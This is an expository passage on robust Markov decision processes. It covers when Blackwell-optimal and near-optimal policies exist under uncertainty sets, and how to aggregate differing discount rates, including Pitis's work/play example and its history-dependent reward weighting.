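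Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, study which policies exist when the decision maker is very patient. They assume that the uncertainty set is compact, so it contains the limits of its sequences.

| Uncertainty set | Policy with the best worst-case long-run average | Blackwell-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | Exists, and can be pure and stationary | May not exist |
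| sa-rectangular and definable | Exists, and can be pure and stationary | Exists, and can be pure and stationary |
| s-rectangular and convex | May not exist, and may have to depend on the date | May not exist |

A Blackwell-optimal policy here must have the best worst-case value at every sufficiently low discount rate. The values of two stationary policies can cross only finitely often when the transition rule is known, but when it is uncertain, the worst rule changes with the discount rate. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct two actions whose uncertainty sets have curved boundaries that cross infinitely often, so the better action keeps changing as the rate falls to zero. This cannot happen with definable sets, which are built from sufficiently simple functions and include virtually all the sa-rectangular sets used in practice.

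Even when the better action keeps changing as the discount rate falls, the loss from keeping to one policy can become negligible. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that for every compact sa-rectangular set, there is a single pure stationary policy that, for every ε > 0, is within ε of the best worst-case value at all sufficiently low discount rates. The same policy works for every ε, and only the range of rates changes.

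Goyal and Grand-Clement state that Blackwell-optimal policies exist for r-rectangular sets. This cannot hold for all compact convex r-rectangular sets, because every sa-rectangular set is also r-rectangular, and Grand-Clément and colleagues have a counterexample with a compact convex sa-rectangular set. Their later paper describes Goyal and Grand-Clement's result as limited to polyhedral sets, which have flat sides and finitely many corners.

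Grand-Clément and colleagues also show that there may be no worst transition rule. In their example, the process starts in a state with payoff 0 and leaves it with probability α per period. When it leaves, it moves with probability up to 1 − α to a state where the payoff is −1 forever, and otherwise to one where it is 0 forever. The worst long-run average for a given positive α is −(1 − α), which approaches −1 as α shrinks. But at α = 0 the process never leaves, and the average is 0.

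With discounting there is a worst α, but it depends on the discount rate. At a rate of 1 percent it is about 0.09 and gives a value of −0.82, and at 0.01 percent it is about 0.01 and gives −0.98. So the more patient the decision maker is, the closer the worst transition rule comes to one under which nothing ever goes wrong.

For s-rectangular sets, even a near-optimal policy may have to be non-stationary. Grand-Clément and colleagues give the example of the Big Match, in which Player 1 faces an opponent whose probability of choosing 0 is unknown but never changes. The policy with the best worst-case discounted value is stationary. But every stationary policy has a worst-case long-run average of 0, while Player 1 can secure 1/2 by randomising once in the first period. So a policy that solves the worst-case problem at a low enough discount rate will also do well in the long run for sa-rectangular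 sets, but may not for s-rectangular ones.

### Averaging discount rates

A group whose members discount at different rates could use a single valuation in place of the members' own. Weitzman and Gollier's method produces a single valuation from a range of possible rates by averaging the discount factors. Neyman prefers to keep the whole set of valuations, because an average may not represent the members faithfully.

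For example, suppose one member discounts at 10 percent and the other at 90 percent, and the group can have either 1 now and 0 in every later period, or 0 now and 1 in every later period. Both options have an average value of 0.5 across the two members, but whichever one the group chooses, one member gets 0.1 instead of 0.9. Even a coin toss leaves each of them 0.4 short, so no robust plan with a small ε exists. Looking for a robust plan therefore reveals a conflict that the average hides.

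Alternatively, the group could act only when one stream is at least as good as another at every discount rate. This is a weaker requirement than the comparison of running totals. An investment that pays 1 in period 1, costs 2 in period 2 and pays 1 in period 3 has a total discounted value of 1 − 2γ + γ² = (1 − γ)² at discount factor γ. This is never negative, so everyone who discounts exponentially would accept the investment. But its running totals are 1, −1 and 0, and someone with a two-year lease would reject it because its average payoff over the first two periods is −0.5.

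Averaging time preferences can also make choices inconsistent over time. Neyman cites a 2015 theorem by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, who proved that no time-consistent preference can represent a group with different time preferences while respecting unanimity and avoiding a dictator. But Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke (2018) found conditions under which a planner who represents several generations can discount exponentially and still meet both requirements.

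Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Adding up the discounted payoffs gives

- 1.00 for playing forever;
- 3.00 for working forever;
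- 3.20 for playing once and then working forever;
- 3.18 for playing twice and then working forever.

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. If the person makes the same calculation each day, they will play every day and end up with the worst of the four plans, although each decision looked best when they made it.

Pitis proves that this difficulty is general. He assumes that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the axioms of expected utility and are dynamically consistent. He also assumes that the combined preference is indifferent whenever all the objectives are, and that every objective has some influence. If the combined preference gives each objective a fixed weight, it must have the same discount factor as every objective, which is impossible when the objectives' discount factors differ.

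His solution is to multiply the weight on each objective by that objective's discount factor after each period. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the person keeps to the plan.

Pitis concludes that the combined reward for an action must depend on the history, not only the current state. In this example, both discount factors are constant, so the date is enough, and "play on day 1, then work" is a Markov policy in Neyman's sense. If the factors depend on states and actions, the decision maker needs to keep a running record of one number for each objective.

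Updating the weights in this way gives the first period's preferences permanent control, which is hard to justify when the periods stand for different generations or when tastes change. Pitis therefore suggests gradually replacing the inherited weights with current ones. He gives an example in which a taste for daily play turns into a taste for occasional play over ten days. Judged by the first day's preferences, following those preferences completely is worth 3.20 and ignoring them is worth 2.64. If the inherited weights keep a share of 0.9 at each update, the person plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.11 by the same measure.

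If all the members of a group are patient, they may not need to combine their preferences. Suppose nobody's discount rate exceeds δ. Then any mixture of their valuations, including one recalculated at a later date, puts a weight of at most δ on the first payoff. The members' valuations and the mixtures are all within δ of a patient valuation. In a finite Markov decision process with δ small enough, one stationary policy is therefore near-optimal for every member at every date. The group has little reason to abandon this policy even if it recalculates the mixture each day.

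Measuring time in days instead of years does not make this condition easier to meet, because δ must shrink with the discount rate per period. The approach also cannot help the procrastinator, whose discount rate for play is 50 percent a day.
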